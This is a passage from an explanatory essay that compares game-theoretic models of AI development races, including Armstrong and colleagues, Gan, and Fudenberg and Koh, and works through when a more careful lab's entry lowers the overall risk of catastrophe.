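Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1 in *n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and it has now made that win riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams cut safety until the gain equals the cost, at

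**s = µ ÷ (e × n)**

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making a win riskier.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

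| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. In some cases, though, adding teams lowers the risk. If teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5% when *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 6. This is because only weak teams gamble in that case, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

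The model poses a problem for a company that joins the race because it is more careful. Every team in it has the same motives, and competition alone determines how careful they are. When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, a sixth team raises the risk from 60% to 67%, whoever founds it. The newcomer could offset this by making all the teams less hostile to one another, enough to lower *e* from 1 to about 0.83. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which is roughly the opposite of what happened when people who distrusted Google, and then OpenAI, founded new companies. However, their model leaves out the possibility that some developers care more about safety, which is the companies' main claim.

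### What newer models change

Later researchers have questioned both main results. The original model assumes that even the smallest lead decides the race and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) relaxed both assumptions in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*. If luck also affects who wins, telling teams about each other's capabilities often makes the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. If the losers' systems can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because each team relies on the others to be careful.

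Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes the race less reckless. Gan (2026), however, finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that more labs make each lab race harder. Because these results conflict, it would be wrong to claim that economic theory shows an additional AI company to be either harmful or harmless.

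Gan's model is the most detailed about AI. In the model, three labs divide their computing power between customers, research on making AI more capable, and research on safety. Each lab gains from arriving first but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. When the labs race, they get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. If they kept racing but had to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, the chance would still be about 54%.

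These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would choose the assumed speed. The comparison between policies is more informative than the totals. If one lab slows to the safer pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the benefit is much smaller than if a rule bound every lab. This supports both the companies' complaint that pausing alone achieves little and the case for a law that binds them all.

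In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still has as much to gain from going faster.

Gan also finds that if all labs published their discoveries immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but do not receive their rivals' work, so the two results do not conflict. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late, keep some research private, and would also be sharing their discoveries with foreign competitors.

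The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh have written two papers on when firms would hold back without a government making them. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei indicated that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) finds that this position is rational when the risk is high, because each firm then wants to stop if its rival does. If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, and trust each other to be rational, they will not race past a certain point. If they are slow to learn that the other has stopped, or trust is low, they may race until disaster strikes. Slightly better monitoring can make things worse, because each firm then prefers to wait until it sees the other stop.

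In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can also slow down and speed up again. They race if the danger is low and go slowly if it is high enough. In between, either behavior can sustain itself, so firms may end up racing even when all of them would be better off going slowly. Restraint is harder when firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the others respond. Openness therefore helps here, whereas it usually hurt in the 2013 model. The later result seems more relevant to companies that have said they want to slow down and now have to trust one another.

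There is some evidence from people as well as from mathematical models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had players choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. The players risked far less than a company does, but weak teams in the 2013 model behave in much the same way.

### When a careful lab lowers the risk

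A simple example with invented numbers shows what a careful lab would have to achieve. Suppose that a rival working alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, that a careful lab has a 10% chance, and that whoever finishes first determines the outcome. If the careful lab enters, the rival hurries and its risk rises to 25%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, which is a reason to expect something like this.

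If the careful lab's chance of finishing first is *p*, the total risk in percent is

**10p + 25(1 − p) = 25 − 15p**

The total risk is below 20% only if *p* is more than one third. A careful lab that is evenly matched with a single rival lowers the total to 17.5%. If it is one of four equally strong labs, and each of the other three has a 25% risk, it raises the total to about 21%.

Competition would probably make the careful lab hurry as well, and the answer is very sensitive to this:

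| Careful lab's own risk | Chance of finishing first that it needs to exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 18% | 71% |
| 20% or more | It cannot lower the total risk |

With an 18% risk, the lab is still clearly more careful than its rival, which now carries a 25% risk, and slightly more careful than the rival would have been alone. But it would need to be a strong favourite to win for its entry to reduce the overall risk. A lab therefore can't justify competing just by showing that it is safer than its competitors, because its entry may have made them more dangerous.

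A company that wants influence can make a better case. If its example leads the rival to adopt safer practices that cut the rival's risk from 20% to 18% despite the competition, total risk falls even if the careful company never finishes first.

The example also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. If both labs finish and either AI could cause a catastrophe independently, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90% × 75%, or 67.5%, so the total risk is 32.5%. Finishing first does not help then. To help, the careful lab would have to cut its rival's risk from 20% to below about 11%, or use its lead to prevent the rival from finishing. A company has no authority to stop a rival, although a government might.
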